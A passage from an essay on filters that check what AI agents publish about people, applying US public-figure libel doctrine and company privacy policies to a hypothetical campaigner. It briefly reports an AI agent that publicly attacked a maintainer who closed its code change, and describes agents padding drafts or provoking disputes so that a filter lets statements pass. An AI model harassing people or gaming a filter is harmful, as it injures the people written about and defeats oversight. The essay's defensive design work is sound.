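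The scope determines only who enters the category. Meta's staff would designate people case by case and keep a list of them, and everyone on the list would receive extra protection from certain types of attack, whatever the post was about.

Meta adopted much of this in October 2021. In *Advancing Our Policies on Online Bullying and Harassment*, Davis announced that journalists and human rights defenders would be protected from content that ranks their looks, as involuntary public figures already were. One reason she gave for other new protections for public figures was that attacks on their appearance are often unrelated to their work. This resembles the legal idea of germaneness, but Meta turned it into a rule about a type of attack. Meta published its definition of the category after the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, recommended doing so.

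Meta's current *Bullying and Harassment* policy keeps the category and broadens "human rights activism" to "activism". Public figures now include national and state officials, candidates for those offices, people with over one million followers and people who receive "substantial news coverage". The published definition no longer specifies how many headlines make someone a public figure.

Meta protects adults in the limited category from content such as claims about their sexual activity and comparisons to vermin. It gives private adults more protection by also removing claims about their romantic involvement and negative claims about their character or ability, if they report the post themselves.

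An outbound filter that put Quinn in either category would give wrong answers. If the policy treated her as a limited scope public figure, it would leave up a claim that she was having a romance with a colleague, even though this had nothing to do with the incinerator. If it treated her as a private adult, she could have a post removed for calling her incompetent to judge a traffic forecast. That post might be unfair, but it is about the argument she chose to make in public.

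Meta didn't ask whether each post contributed to a public debate because free expression experts told the company that allowing only such content would interfere with the way people naturally talk. This is a good objection to filtering the posts of millions of people who discuss celebrities with their friends. It is weaker for an agent's drafts, since blocking a sentence in a draft doesn't prevent any person from expressing the same opinion.

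Combining the person with the type of information is still a real improvement on using the person alone. A filter might have one rule for Quinn's health, another for her family and so on. The minimum number of errors is then the sum of the minimums for each type:

| Type of information | Germane | Not germane | Fewest errors with one rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Health | 1 | 1 | 1 |
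| Family | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Work | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 2 |

This total can never be higher than min(g, u), and here it falls from four to two. The two remaining errors come from types that contain both kinds of statement. A rule against health details removes the mention of Quinn's depression, but also the mention of the asthma she gave as a reason for her campaign. A rule that permits statements about her work allows through the letters her pupils wrote to the council, but also the complaint about an essay grade.

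OpenAI has fine-tuned an internal version of Privacy Filter that has separate labels for private and public information of the same type. For example, an official state residence is a public address, while the same official's family home would presumably be a private one. These labels let the filter mask some of an official's addresses and leave others visible, but they still don't connect an address with a controversy.

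### Adding the topic

Libel law suggests classifying person-topic pairs, each consisting of a person and one controversy. The filter can then pass mentions of Quinn's asthma and block mentions of her depression, because she made only her asthma part of the dispute.

The filter has to compare the controversy with each statement, not with the draft as a whole. All ten statements appear in a draft about the incinerator, so a filter that checked only whether Quinn was public on the draft's subject would pass all of them and make the same four errors as the label "public". The third step of the legal test, germaneness, avoids these errors.

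A perfect topic check makes no errors in this example, but only because the table has already settled which statements are germane. A real filter will misjudge some. If it gets a fraction e of the statements wrong, it makes fewer errors than the best person-level label as long as

e < min(g, u) / (g + u)

For Quinn, a topic check beats a single label if its error rate is below 40%, which even a mediocre check can achieve. To beat the best set of rules based on type of information, its error rate must be below 20%. These comparisons count every error equally, although exposing someone's medical history is usually worse than cutting a sentence about a petition.

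### The rules that AI developers publish

The companies that make the models also publish rules on personal information. These rules affect what an agent writes, before any outbound filter checks it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, included a commitment to safeguard people's privacy "in their interactions with AI", which most naturally covers the people using a model, not the people it writes about. OpenAI issued a substantial revision on October 29, 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the revision added a section called "Consider context carefully", on using context and memory with respect for privacy. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI now emphasizes the exposure of private personal information when it explains what its highest-level rules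 are for. Users and developers cannot override those rules, because only the Model Spec can set rules at that level.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes two of the new examples. In one, a user's friend Leo has recently stopped drinking, and ChatGPT writes an invitation to ramen and mini-golf for his birthday without mentioning his sobriety. In the other, a user who has told ChatGPT she is pregnant asks it to email colleagues about changing the restaurant, and the email mentions only dietary restrictions.

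In the second example, the pregnancy is relevant to the choice of restaurant, but the user confided it in private and has not chosen to tell her colleagues. Neither a person-level label nor a topic check accounts for this. OpenAI is asking the model to consider who supplied a fact and who will read it. A filter for public statements must do the same when an agent has learned something from its operator's private messages. But Leo and the pregnant user have no public role, so the examples don't show how the model should treat a campaigner. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the revised document.

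In an archived privacy notice, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes rules for training Claude that protect privacy, "particularly of non-public figures". But the two principles it quotes do not mention fame. One is to choose the response "most respectful of everyone's privacy", and the other is to choose the response with the least personal information about others. Applied literally, the second would favor leaving out Quinn's petition as well as her depression.

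That notice may no longer describe Anthropic's approach. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude, so it would override any older conflicting rule.

Anthropic's rules for its customers depend on the type of information. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* quotes a clause against misusing or collecting private information without permission, such as non-public contact details, health data and biometric data. The clause makes no exception for famous people. It would cover Quinn's treatment for depression but probably not the asthma she described at a public meeting, since that is no longer private.

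| Design or rule | What decides the answer | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues' image prompt | Whether a model recognizes a public figure | Person |
| Meta's follower and headline counts | How much attention the person receives | Person |
| Anthropic's archived privacy notice | Extra care for people who are not public figures | Person |
| OpenAI's Privacy Filter | Whether a name or other identifier seems to belong to a private person | Person with type of information |
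| Meta's current harassment policy | The person's category and the type of attack | Person with type of information |
| Anthropic's usage policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas | Whether the information is private and of a sensitive type | Type of information, for everyone |
| OpenAI's examples, as reported by Clubic | Who confided the fact and who will read it | Person with audience |

None of these rules makes the answer depend on a particular controversy.

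### Where one label is enough

Person-level labels save work because the filter can look up a name once and reuse the answer for every later draft, while a topic check has to identify the controversy and examine each statement. Meta's paper listed "No additional operational lift" as an advantage of keeping the old definition, and counted the work of designating people by hand as a disadvantage of the new category. Judging every statement against a controversy would take far more work than designating people by hand, although a language model could now do much of it.

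Labels are also consistent. Two reviewers who count followers will get the same number, but they may well disagree about whether a campaigner's asthma belongs in an article. Labels are easy to audit too. If a filter labels Quinn public because of five headlines, she can ask to see them and point out that one is about another Mara Quinn. To challenge a topic check, she would need the controversy record and the filter's reason for each statement.

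For some people, these advantages make a single label the better choice. A head of state is public in nearly every aspect of life, so u is close to zero. If 98 out of 100 statements about a president are proper to publish, the label "public" makes two errors, while a topic check that gets 5% of statements wrong makes five. A single label also works for someone with no part in any controversy, because g is then zero.

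A fixed rule also works well for home addresses. Hardly any article needs them, so a filter can remove them for everybody, with an exception for places like official residences. Meta similarly protects everyone, however famous, from threats to release their home address. This rule depends almost entirely on the type of information rather than on the person's label.

Agents write about people who have done something, such as closing a code change or leading a campaign. Many of these people, like Scott Shambaugh, are public on one topic and private on the rest. A single label therefore fails more often for them than it would for people chosen at random, most of whom are plainly private and a few of whom are plainly famous.

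A sensible filter can label people in the easy cases and check the topic only in the others. It would first remove home addresses and account numbers, whoever they belong to, and then label heads of state and people with no public role. Quinn should get the topic check instead of a label. If the filter labels her to save time, it will be wrong at least four times in ten, however accurately it counts her headlines.

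## How to define the controversy

A filter has to define the topic before it can check whether a statement about Mara Quinn falls within it, so a bad definition can make the check go wrong. In an article about the incinerator permit, a sentence about her donation to a school board candidate seems off topic, but it fits if the filter has labeled the article "local politics".

The legal test requires a specific public dispute whose outcome matters to outsiders. The dispute need not be political, a point Tamm made in *Waldbaum* by citing a football player's libel suit. The people discussing it also don't have to be the ones who will decide it. Quinn's neighbors have no vote on the permit, but they have good reason to discuss how their council members should vote.

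### Why public interest is not enough

In the late 1960s, a Florida court dissolved the marriage of an heir to the Firestone tire fortune after a trial that ran on and off for 17 months. *Time* magazine printed a short notice that misstated the grounds for the divorce. The wife sued, and a jury awarded her $100,000. *Time* argued that she was a public figure because the Florida Supreme Court had called the divorce a "cause célèbre".

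The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Time, Inc. v. Firestone* (1976). *Time* was treating every controversy that interests the public as a public controversy, and that would have brought back the topic-only rule that the Court had abandoned in Gertz. The wife had not chosen to publicize her marriage, and she could end it legally only by going to court. (She did not win outright. The justices sent the case back because no Florida court had determined whether *Time* was at fault.)

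Mary Alice Firestone may have held a few press conferences during her divorce trial. The U.S. Supreme Court thought these did not make her a public figure, because talking to reporters could not have changed the outcome of the divorce and she had not used the press conferences to promote another cause. A filter that counted interviews would have classified her as public.

Tamm took *Firestone* to mean that an essentially private matter does not become a public controversy just because people are curious about it. He added that such disputes seldom have much effect on anyone outside them. But a court case can set off a controversy about something else, such as whether a prosecutor should have brought the charges or how the judge ran the trial. If a judge sealed the file in Quinn's divorce and the town began to argue about secrecy in the courts, the filter could open a record on secrecy, but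 her marriage would still not be the question in dispute.

A filter can reasonably assume that a family dispute is not a public controversy and leave any exception to a human reviewer. One federal appeals court did accept that a long, heavily publicized custody fight had become a public controversy, but it treated the child's grandparents as private figures because they had spoken mainly in self-defense.

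### Disputes inside other disputes

A town arguing about an incinerator is usually also arguing about traffic, emissions and what else to do with its trash, so the controversy can be defined narrowly or broadly. In footnote 27 of *Waldbaum*, Tamm declined to tell judges which definition to use. He reasoned that a narrow controversy has fewer participants, so fewer people can be prominent in it, while a broad one has many participants but few who can affect the result. Under the footnote, a person who plays a major role in one part of a larger dispute but has little influence on the rest is a public figure for statements about that part, but remains private for the overall controversy and its other phases.

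A program can store this as a tree, with each question placed under the wider question it belongs to:

```
How should the county deal with its waste?
|-- Should the council permit the incinerator?   [Quinn leads the opposition]
|   |-- Is the traffic forecast too low?
|   `-- Would the emissions be safe?
`-- Should households pay for each bag of trash?
```

Quinn is a public figure only on the permit question. An agent writing about the county's waste plans in general should treat her as private unless the discussion turns to the incinerator. She is also private in the argument over charging by the bag, even though many of the same people may attend the meetings.

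She could still become a public figure on another branch by acting there, such as by organizing a protest against the charge. In *Little v. Breland* (1996), the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia found that Carl Little was a public figure at two levels. He had become president of a corporation that marketed a new $60 million convention center in Mobile, Alabama, and left within weeks. The court found one controversy over the corporation's leadership, which had begun before he arrived, and another over his own unexplained departure. It listed separate evidence that each controversy existed, but it examined his role only once. A filter should examine the person's role at each level, because the evidence will often be strong at one and weak at the other.

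The footnote leaves open whether status passes downward. The Fourth Circuit's *Hatfill v. the New York Times Co* (2008) shows what can happen if it does. Steven Hatfill was a biodefense scientist who had lectured, briefed officials and given interviews about how badly prepared the United States was for a biological attack. In 2002 a columnist at The New York Times pointed to him as a suspect in the anthrax letters that had killed five people the year before. The Justice Department later cleared him. Hatfill argued that the controversy was over who had sent the letters, and that he had played no prominent part in it. The newspaper argued that the controversy was over the threat of bioterrorism and the country's readiness for it.

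The court agreed with the newspaper and treated the letters as an example within the larger debate. As a result, Hatfill's campaign for better defenses meant that he had to prove actual malice over an accusation of murder. In effect, his status on the broad topic passed to the narrower one. The judges relied on their earlier decision about a self-described expert on the military use of dolphins. A magazine had suggested he might have given secrets to other countries, and the court had defined the controversy as the broad subject rather than the question of who had leaked the information.

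This is a poor rule for a filter. Someone who speaks often about a danger invites questions about their expertise and arguments, but it is much less clear that they invite accusations of having caused it. Applying a person's public-figure status on a larger question to a smaller one within it makes sense when the smaller question is part of the case for or against the larger one. Quinn leads the opposition to the permit, so an agent may report that she has not answered the company's emissions figures, even if she has never spoken about emissions. Suppose somebody leaks an early draft of the traffic forecast. The question of who leaked it is also part of the permit dispute, but leading the campaign is no evidence that she leaked it. The filter should refer any statement accusing her to a human.

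### Four ways to represent a controversy

The tree shows how disputes fit together, but each entry still needs a form that a program can use. The simplest is a subject label, such as "waste policy", which a language model picks from a list or makes up after reading some text. Labels are easy to produce and good enough for finding the right part of an archive, but they don't specify the sides of a dispute, its dates, or where the subject stops. The judge's "gun rights" in Mark Walters's suit against OpenAI had this fault.

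Including a place in the description helps define the controversy. According to Waste360's *Figure of Speech*, the Georgia Supreme Court found that a man named Cannon was a limited-purpose public figure because of his part in the solid waste controversy in Crisp County. That description works as long as the county has only one controversy about waste, but if another begins the following year, the same label will cover both.

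Another method is to group news reports that seem to be about the same thing. It goes back to topic detection and tracking, research that the United States defense research agency DARPA began funding in the 1990s. The researchers wanted programs that could follow a story through a stream of news. They defined an event as a particular thing that happens at a particular time and place, such as the eruption of one volcano on one day, rather than volcanic eruptions in general. They later defined a topic as an initial event or activity together with everything directly related to it.

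A typical system of this kind turns each report into a list of numbers based on its words and compares it with existing groups. If the report is similar enough to one of them, it joins that group. Otherwise it starts a new one. A system built today would more likely use embeddings, lists of numbers from a neural network that are similar for texts with similar meanings. This lets it match "the burner" in one report with "the waste-to-energy plant" in another. A language model can write a title for the finished group.

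These groups capture time and the amount of coverage well, and nobody has to decide in advance what to look for. But the definition of a topic doesn't require disagreement, so the reports on the Firestone divorce would have formed an excellent group. The method also depends heavily on how similar two reports have to be. A strict setting splits the traffic forecast and the emissions figures into separate stories, while a loose one merges the incinerator with every other item about the council. A profile of Quinn's marriage that keeps mentioning the incinerator may well join the group, and the filter would then treat the marriage as part of the story.

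Stating the controversy as a question avoids several of these problems. A person or a language model reads the earlier coverage and writes down the question people disagree about, such as "Should the town council grant a permit for the incinerator?" Anyone can then see what would count as an answer, who is on each side and roughly which facts would help to decide it. The main danger is that a model asked for a question will always supply one, even if nobody was disputing it. The filter should therefore require a source for each of at least two opposing answers.

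One sentence can also involve two disputes. The opinion in *Lundell Mfg. Company v. ABC, Inc* reproduces a television report from a county in Georgia, where taxpayers were angry about a $3 million debt for a garbage recycling machine. The reporter said that they had never approved the machine and that it did not work. Whether the machine worked is a separate question from whether the county should have borrowed the money without a vote, and the manufacturer's reputation depended mainly on the machine. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP), a jury awarded the manufacturer more than $1 million, the trial judge set the award aside because he thought the report substantially true, and an appeals court reversed his decision. A filter with a single record for "the garbage machine" would have had trouble distinguishing a complaint about the county's finances from a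 claim about the company's product.

The most detailed option is a graph, which stores people, organizations and events as points and the relations between them as links. A model extracts the links from earlier reports, such as "Quinn spoke at the March meeting" or "the company applied for the permit", and attaches a date and a source to each. The graph records what a person did in a dispute, not just how often the press mentioned them.

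A graph's weakness is that almost everything in it connects to everything else. Quinn is linked to the permit and her husband to Quinn, so her marriage is two steps from the permit, no further away than the company's engineers. A filter that measured relevance by counting steps would include the marriage. The builder can prevent this by storing only people's actions in the dispute, not their family ties, addresses or health. A mistaken link is also harder to notice in a large graph than a mistaken sentence is on a page, especially if the program has merged two people with the same name.

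The methods work best together. A label helps the filter find candidate records, grouping helps it collect the earlier reports, and a small graph of actions shows who took part. But the written question should set the boundary of the controversy, because it is the only one of the four that both comes close to what the legal test requires and can be checked by a reviewer in a few seconds.

### The record for the incinerator dispute

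The controversy record puts these pieces into a fixed form. For Quinn's campaign it might look like this:

| Field | Entry | What the filter does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Should the town council grant a permit for the waste incinerator? | Compares each statement with it |
| Wider question | How should the county deal with its waste? | Stops Quinn's status from passing upward |
| Questions within it | Is the traffic forecast too low? Would the emissions be safe? | Counts arguments about them as part of the dispute |
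| Outsiders affected | People living near the site or the truck route; households that pay for waste collection | Confirms that the outcome matters beyond the participants |
| Dates | Application February 24, 2026; record opened March 7; council vote due November 17 | Checks that the dispute came before the draft |
| Participants and roles | Quinn: leads the opposition, spoke on March 5, started a petition. Mayor: supports the plan. Traffic consultant: wrote the forecast, has taken no side in public | Decides who is public on this question |
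| Points raised by participants | Traffic, emissions, cost, Quinn's asthma | Shows which personal matters someone has brought into the dispute themselves |
| Sources | Council notice, February 24; meeting minutes, March 5; local newspaper, March 7; regional radio, March 20 | Lets a reviewer, or Quinn, check every entry |

The record includes the consultant even though the filter treats him as private. Without his entry, the program could not distinguish someone it had already classified as private from someone it had never processed. The filter can also use the entry to record any change, such as a newspaper column in which he defends the plan.

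A person can have more than one role, so the field needs to allow several. In Cannon's case, Waste360 quotes the Georgia court's finding that he had "blurred the distinction" between his private business and his public efforts to develop the project. If the owner of the company applying for the permit also spoke for the plan at public meetings, the record should list both facts. An agent could then discuss the company's interest in the permit without treating all of the owner's businesses as open to comment.

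The record holds information about named people, and somebody could steal it or publish it by accident, so it should contain nothing that the filter is meant to keep out of print. It should include "Quinn's asthma" because she raised it at a public meeting, but it should not mention her depression, even as an example of something to block.

### How breadth changes the result

The wording of the question affects the result more than any other field does. The table shows how the filter handles six statements about Quinn under three definitions of the controversy, assuming that it treats her as a public figure each time and checks only whether the statement fits the topic.

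| Statement | "The incinerator permit" | "Waste policy" | "Local politics" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She told a public meeting that the traffic forecast was too low | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| She started a petition to delay the vote | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The county once fined her for leaving trash beside a full dumpster | Block | Pass | Pass |
| She donated to a school board candidate | Block | Block | Pass |
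| She has separated from her husband, who once ran for the council | Block | Block | Pass |
| She once received treatment for depression | Block | Block | Block |

Two statements pass under the narrowest description, three under "waste policy" and five under "local politics", though the facts about Quinn are the same each time. Describing the controversy as "local politics" therefore causes the filter to make three additional errors, even though many people would accept that phrase as a fair summary of the article.

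A broad topic can also make the filter too strict. If it applies footnote 27 properly, it will check whether Quinn is prominent in waste policy as a whole and classify her as private because she has fought only one permit. It will then block all six statements, including the two about her campaign. A court would probably notice the mistake and look for a more specific controversy, but a program will do so only if its designers have given it a tree to search.

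A definition can also be too narrow, as the Supreme Court of Texas found in *WFAA-TV, Inc. v. McLemore* (1998). John McLemore was a television reporter who had followed federal agents onto a religious sect's compound near Waco in 1993, when a raid ended in a gunfight. Another station later broadcast footage of him while reporting that agents blamed the local media for warning the sect. A lower court defined the controversy as McLemore's "personal ethical standards as a journalist" and held that he was a private figure. The state supreme court defined it as why the raid had failed. McLemore had reported live from the scene and spoken to other journalists about his part in it, so the court held that he was a public figure on that question.

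The lower court treated the accusation itself as the controversy. This definition appeals to anyone who wants to protect people from accusations, but people seldom have a prominent role in a debate about an accusation that nobody has made yet. Viewers had started calling McLemore's station to criticize him after a national program aired the suspicion. A filter that used this definition would classify hardly anyone as a public figure, and it would block fair criticism along with the accusations.

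Removing the person's name from the question is a quick way to catch the mistake. "Should the council grant the permit?" and "Why did the raid fail?" don't depend on a name, but "Are McLemore's ethical standards adequate?" makes no sense without one. The check would also have caught the trial judge's description of the issues in *Waldbaum*, which included "Waldbaum's efforts". Tamm described the controversies without naming him. The check isn't conclusive, since the court in *Little* accepted a controversy about one man's departure. But that dispute was part of a larger one about who should run a publicly funded body, and the tree would show the connection. If a question depends on someone's name and has no wider question above it, a human should review it before the filter uses it.

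### The circularity problem

A filter also needs a source for its definition of the controversy, and the most convenient one is the draft it is checking. There is legal precedent for this. In 2014 *Rolling Stone* published, and later retracted, an article about how the University of Virginia had handled a student's report of sexual assault. Nicole Eramo, the associate dean who received such reports, sued over how the article portrayed her. In *Eramo v. Rolling Stone, LLC* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia defined the controversy "through a fair reading of the Article in its entirety" as the university's response to allegations of sexual assault. Eramo had given local interviews on the subject and written an opinion piece about the university's procedures, so the court held that she was a limited-purpose public figure.

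The judge took this method from *Hatfill*. It is sensible because courts that looked only at the sentences a plaintiff complains about would repeat the lower court's mistake in McLemore's case. Virginia Defamation Lawyer's *Limited Purpose Public Figures Must Prove Malice*, a law firm's commentary on the ruling, says the controversy can be "loosely defined as the subject matter of the publication at issue", rather than the stir the publication causes.

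It is dangerous for a filter to define the controversy by summarizing the draft, because the more an agent writes about someone's private life, the more of it the filter allows. Suppose a draft opens with four paragraphs about an incinerator permit. The filter summarizes them as "whether the council should permit the incinerator", and a sentence about Mara Quinn's depression doesn't fit. If the agent then adds several paragraphs about her childhood, marriage and moods, the filter summarizes the new draft as "Mara Quinn, the woman behind the incinerator fight", and the sentence about her depression is now on topic.

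The difference between the two designs comes down to one line:

```
circular:     controversy = summarize(draft)
independent:  controversy = find_record(sources published before the draft)

either way:   fits = germane(statement, person, controversy)
```

Under a circular definition of the controversy, a statement counts as part of the evidence for its own relevance, whereas nothing the agent adds to the draft can change an independent definition. Developers can test for independence by inserting a page about Quinn's marriage into a draft and checking that the question in the record stays exactly the same.

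The *Eramo* court avoided complete circularity because it used the article only to set the scope of the controversy. It checked separately that the dispute predated the article, citing Eramo's earlier media appearances and a federal civil rights investigation of the university. A judge also hears from both sides. In *Hatfill*, the scientist and the newspaper proposed different definitions, and the court had to explain its choice. A filter receives input only from the agent. If it returns blocked statements for revision, the agent may well add background until they pass, even without intending to cheat.

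The filter still has to use the draft to choose the right record. If an article mentions truck traffic, the council vote and the company's application, the program can match it to the entry for the permit dispute in the tree. But the filter should use the draft only to select from existing records. The same limit applies to the agent's note on the draft's subject, since an agent could write "local politics" there. If a draft covers two disputes, the filter can select both records and check each statement about Quinn against the one in which she has a role.

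### What independent sources cost

A source is independent if somebody other than the agent or its operator published it before the draft. Council minutes, planning notices, court filings and news reports can qualify. Ten websites carrying the same press release should count as one source, because they show only that one organization wanted attention. The filter should take only the disputed question from these sources. A profile of Quinn's marriage in the local newspaper doesn't make her marriage part of the permit dispute.

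This rule causes delay. Quinn spoke at the public meeting on March 5, the newspaper covered the dispute on March 7, and the radio station followed on March 20. If the filter requires two news outlets, it can't open a record until 15 days after she joined the debate. If it accepts the council's minutes and one newspaper report, it can do so after two days. In a town with one newspaper and no radio station, a dispute might never satisfy the stricter rule. Events in the real case in Mobile moved almost as fast. Little's employer announced his departure on May 15, 1992, the local newspaper put the story on its front page the next day, and the article he sued over appeared on May 20. The court in *Little v. Breland* accepted that a public controversy existed by then.

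Obscure disputes are a harder problem than new ones. When Scott Shambaugh closed the agent's code change in February 2026, a search for news coverage would presumably have found nothing, because the disagreement existed only on the project's own pages. A contributor could still have had a legitimate complaint about the decision. A filter that required press coverage would have blocked the agent's attack, but also a polite post arguing that the maintainers were wrong to reserve the task for beginners.

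One reasonable compromise is to limit what the agent may do when no record exists. It may describe a public decision, link to the page where it appears and argue against the reasons given there. It may not discuss the motives, character or history of the person who made the decision until independent sources show a wider dispute or a human reviewer opens a provisional record. Under this rule, the agent could have criticized the closing of its code change but could not have called Shambaugh insecure. It would also have had to leave out his earlier speed improvements, though they were a fair point.

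## When limited public status begins and ends

A person's part in a dispute changes over time, so a filter needs dates as well as a topic. Mara Quinn was a private figure on the incinerator issue until she spoke at the March meeting, and she may become one again some years after the council votes. Courts have largely settled how to judge when public status begins, but not when it ends.

### Attention that the publisher created

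In March 1975 Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin began giving a monthly "Golden Fleece" award for what he saw as wasteful government spending. The second award went to three federal agencies that had spent almost half a million dollars over seven years on research by Ronald Hutchinson. Hutchinson, who ran the research department of a state hospital in Michigan, was looking for an objective measure of aggression, such as how animals clench their jaws under stress. NASA and the Navy hoped his work would help people who had to live in close quarters in space or under the sea. In a press release sent to 275 members of the news media, Proxmire claimed that Hutchinson had "made a fortune from his monkeys". He then repeated the main points in a newsletter sent to about 100,000 people.

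Hutchinson sued, and two lower courts held that he was a public figure because he had applied for public money, his grants had received local coverage, and newspapers had printed his reply to the award. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979). Before the award, Hutchinson had been about as well known as countless other researchers. He gained access to the press after the alleged libel and used it only to respond. The justices concluded that people accused of defamation cannot "create their own defense by making the claimant a public figure". They also refused to treat general concern about public spending as the controversy, because everyone who benefited from a research grant would then be a public figure.

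A year later the D.C. Circuit adopted the same principle in footnote 19 of *Waldbaum*. The footnote is about all-purpose public figures, but Judge Tamm's test for limited-purpose figures also covers only existing disputes. Judging status in advance also gives a publisher time to investigate further and an individual time to withdraw from public life.

The rule excludes even minor evidence that appeared after publication. In *Wilson v. The Daily Gazette Company*, Justice Davis (2003) considered a West Virginia newspaper's report of a rumor about a 17-year-old athlete's behavior after a basketball championship. The newspaper included a biography on a university website among its evidence of his fame, but Davis called it irrelevant because the university had posted it after the articles appeared. The newspaper also failed to show that anyone had been arguing about sportsmanship before it raised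 the subject.

### The cut-off date

An agent can create attention much faster than a senator with a mailing list. Suppose that on April 2 an agent publishes a post accusing the incinerator's traffic consultant of rigging his forecast. Residents share the post, the local newspaper reports the dispute on April 4, and the consultant denies the accusation the next day. On April 6 the agent drafts a second article, which calls him "the controversial consultant" and links to the newspaper. The newspaper is an independent source, but it would have had no dispute to report without the agent's first post.

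The filter should therefore count only independent sources dated before the agent's first involvement in the dispute:

```
cutoff  = date of the first act in the dispute by the agent,
          its operator or another of the operator's agents
counted = independent sources dated before cutoff
```

The cut-off for the consultant is April 2. No source from before that date shows him taking a side, so he is still private, and the filter should refer the accusation to a human no matter how many people have now heard it.

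The rule has to cover more than publishing because an agent can start a dispute with an email or a comment. In the MJ Rathbun incident, for instance, the cut-off would be the day the agent submitted its code change, not the day it published its attack. The rule also has to cover the operator's other agents, because otherwise one agent could provoke a dispute and a second could write about it as an outsider.

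A strict cut-off will sometimes give the wrong answer. An agent that covers planning applications might have reported on the incinerator on February 25, the day after the company applied and eight days before Quinn first spoke. Nothing she did afterwards would count, so that agent could never treat her as a public figure, even though she led the campaign. A human reviewer should be able to set a later date for Quinn after confirming that she joined the dispute for her own reasons. The agent should not be able to change the date itself.

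The cut-off applies only to the evidence for a person's status. Once earlier sources show that Quinn leads the campaign, the agent can report her later actions in it.

### A dispute older than the article

Publishers have a much easier case when a dispute began long before they wrote about it. In *Planet Aid, Inc. v. Reveal*, Judge Thomas (2022) considered a suit by a charity that had placed more than 20,000 clothing donation bins across the United States. In 2016 the Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit news organization, alleged that Planet Aid and Lisbeth Thomsen, the director of a partner charity in Malawi, had misused a government grant of about $23 million. The trial court found several of the reporters' statements false. Planet Aid and Thomsen compared themselves to Hutchinson, arguing that the reporters had made them public figures.

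Thomas rejected the comparison. A Canadian newspaper had questioned the finances of a related clothing network in 1993, before Planet Aid existed. The Boston Globe had examined how Planet Aid spent its money in 2002, and major newspapers in Washington, Chicago and Los Angeles had published similar concerns by 2015. Malawian papers had printed allegations about the partner charity since 2002. Unlike Hutchinson, both plaintiffs had also sought publicity. Planet Aid issued press releases and held galas, and Thomsen was her charity's spokesperson and employed a public relations team.

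The earlier coverage does not have to be about the same grant. The plaintiffs argued that the old disputes concerned donation bins and a prosecution in Denmark and had no connection to American grant money. Thomas answered that an earlier controversy need not match the facts of the disputed report exactly. He treated the grant as one phase of a longer argument about whether the charities used their funds as intended. A filter can apply the same reasoning as long as the question in the older sources covers the new claim. The question of whether these charities spend their money as they say they do covers a government grant but not Thomsen's family.

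The filter's cut-off would have made no difference here. The reporters began investigating in 2014. If their research counted as involvement, the filter would have to ignore the Los Angeles article of August 2015, but it could still use two decades of earlier coverage. Research should set the cut-off only when the agent contacts people in the dispute, because reading old articles draws no attention to anyone.

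### People drawn in against their will

Thomas thought a person could meet the requirement of voluntary participation through a course of conduct that foreseeably invites scrutiny, even without trying to influence any single issue. He cited an architect-engineer in the Virgin Islands who had repeatedly worked on controversial public buildings. Another court had therefore treated the man as a public figure for that work. This reading stretches the word "voluntary" a long way, although the man did choose the projects.

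Some people become prominent in a controversy without choosing to. Courts call them involuntary public figures. The Supreme Court mentioned the possibility in a single sentence of *Gertz*, predicting that true cases would be "exceedingly rare". Davis found only a handful of later courts that had recognized one. They applied the label to an air traffic controller on duty during a plane crash, a security guard, an art restorer and a food processing company. Two courts applied it to women because of their husbands' fame.

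The argument for the category is strongest in the plane crash case, because people who want to know why the plane crashed have to discuss what the controller did. The D.C. Circuit said in *Waldbaum* that reporters covering a controversy can be expected to report a major participant's reply to false statements, so even an unwilling participant has some way to respond.

The argument against it is that such a person has not accepted any risk, which was the more important of the two reasons in *Gertz* for giving public figures less protection. The Fourth Circuit tried to meet this objection in *Wells v. Liddy* (1999), a suit over remarks about the Watergate break-ins. According to Davis, it required a publisher to show three things:

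1. The plaintiff was a central figure in a significant controversy and a regular focus of media reports on it.
2. The disputed statement arose in discussion of that controversy.
3. The plaintiff did something, or failed to do something required, in circumstances where a reasonable person would expect publicity.

The plaintiff in *Wells* was still a private figure because she had not been central to coverage of Watergate. Davis adopted the test for West Virginia and required clear evidence. The third condition makes the person's choices relevant again, which narrows the category considerably. A controller who happened to be on shift might not meet it.

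In *Famously Anonymous*, Cormier takes the stricter view that people whom others drag into a controversy are not limited-purpose public figures. He criticizes the decision in *Tesla, Inc. v. Tripp* (2020). Tripp, a Tesla employee, had offered reporters information about problems at a Tesla factory on the understanding that he would stay anonymous. Tesla identified him, dismissed him and sued him, and he countersued over its statements about him to the press. A federal trial court in Nevada held that he had injected himself into the controversy by talking to reporters. Cormier replies that limited-purpose public figures must put their own personality at the front of the debate, and that an anonymous source does the opposite.

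The court's reasoning has some merit, because the employee did want to influence public opinion of the factory. But his employer made him visible, so an agent working for that employer would be relying on attention its own operator had created. Other agents can usually examine an anonymous source's allegations without discussing the source.

The same disagreement affects anyone who goes viral once. Suppose that, before the incinerator plan, a stranger had filmed Quinn arguing with a parking attendant and five million people had watched the clip. If viewers were only amused, there was no controversy and she remained private. If the clip started a real debate about parking fines, she might be an involuntary public figure under *Waldbaum* unless she refused to take any part in it. But she would probably be private under *Wells*, because few people expect publicity when they argue about a parking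 ticket.

A filter should treat her as private in both cases. The agent can write about parking fines, and even mention the clip, without giving her name or occupation. Many readers could still find out who she was, but the agent's article would not become another search result for her name. The article loses little by leaving these details out, since a debate about fines rarely depends on who one driver is. An article about a plane crash would lose more by leaving out the controller's identity, because the controller's decisions may be the main issue, so the filter should refer a case like that to a human.

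### Replying to an attack

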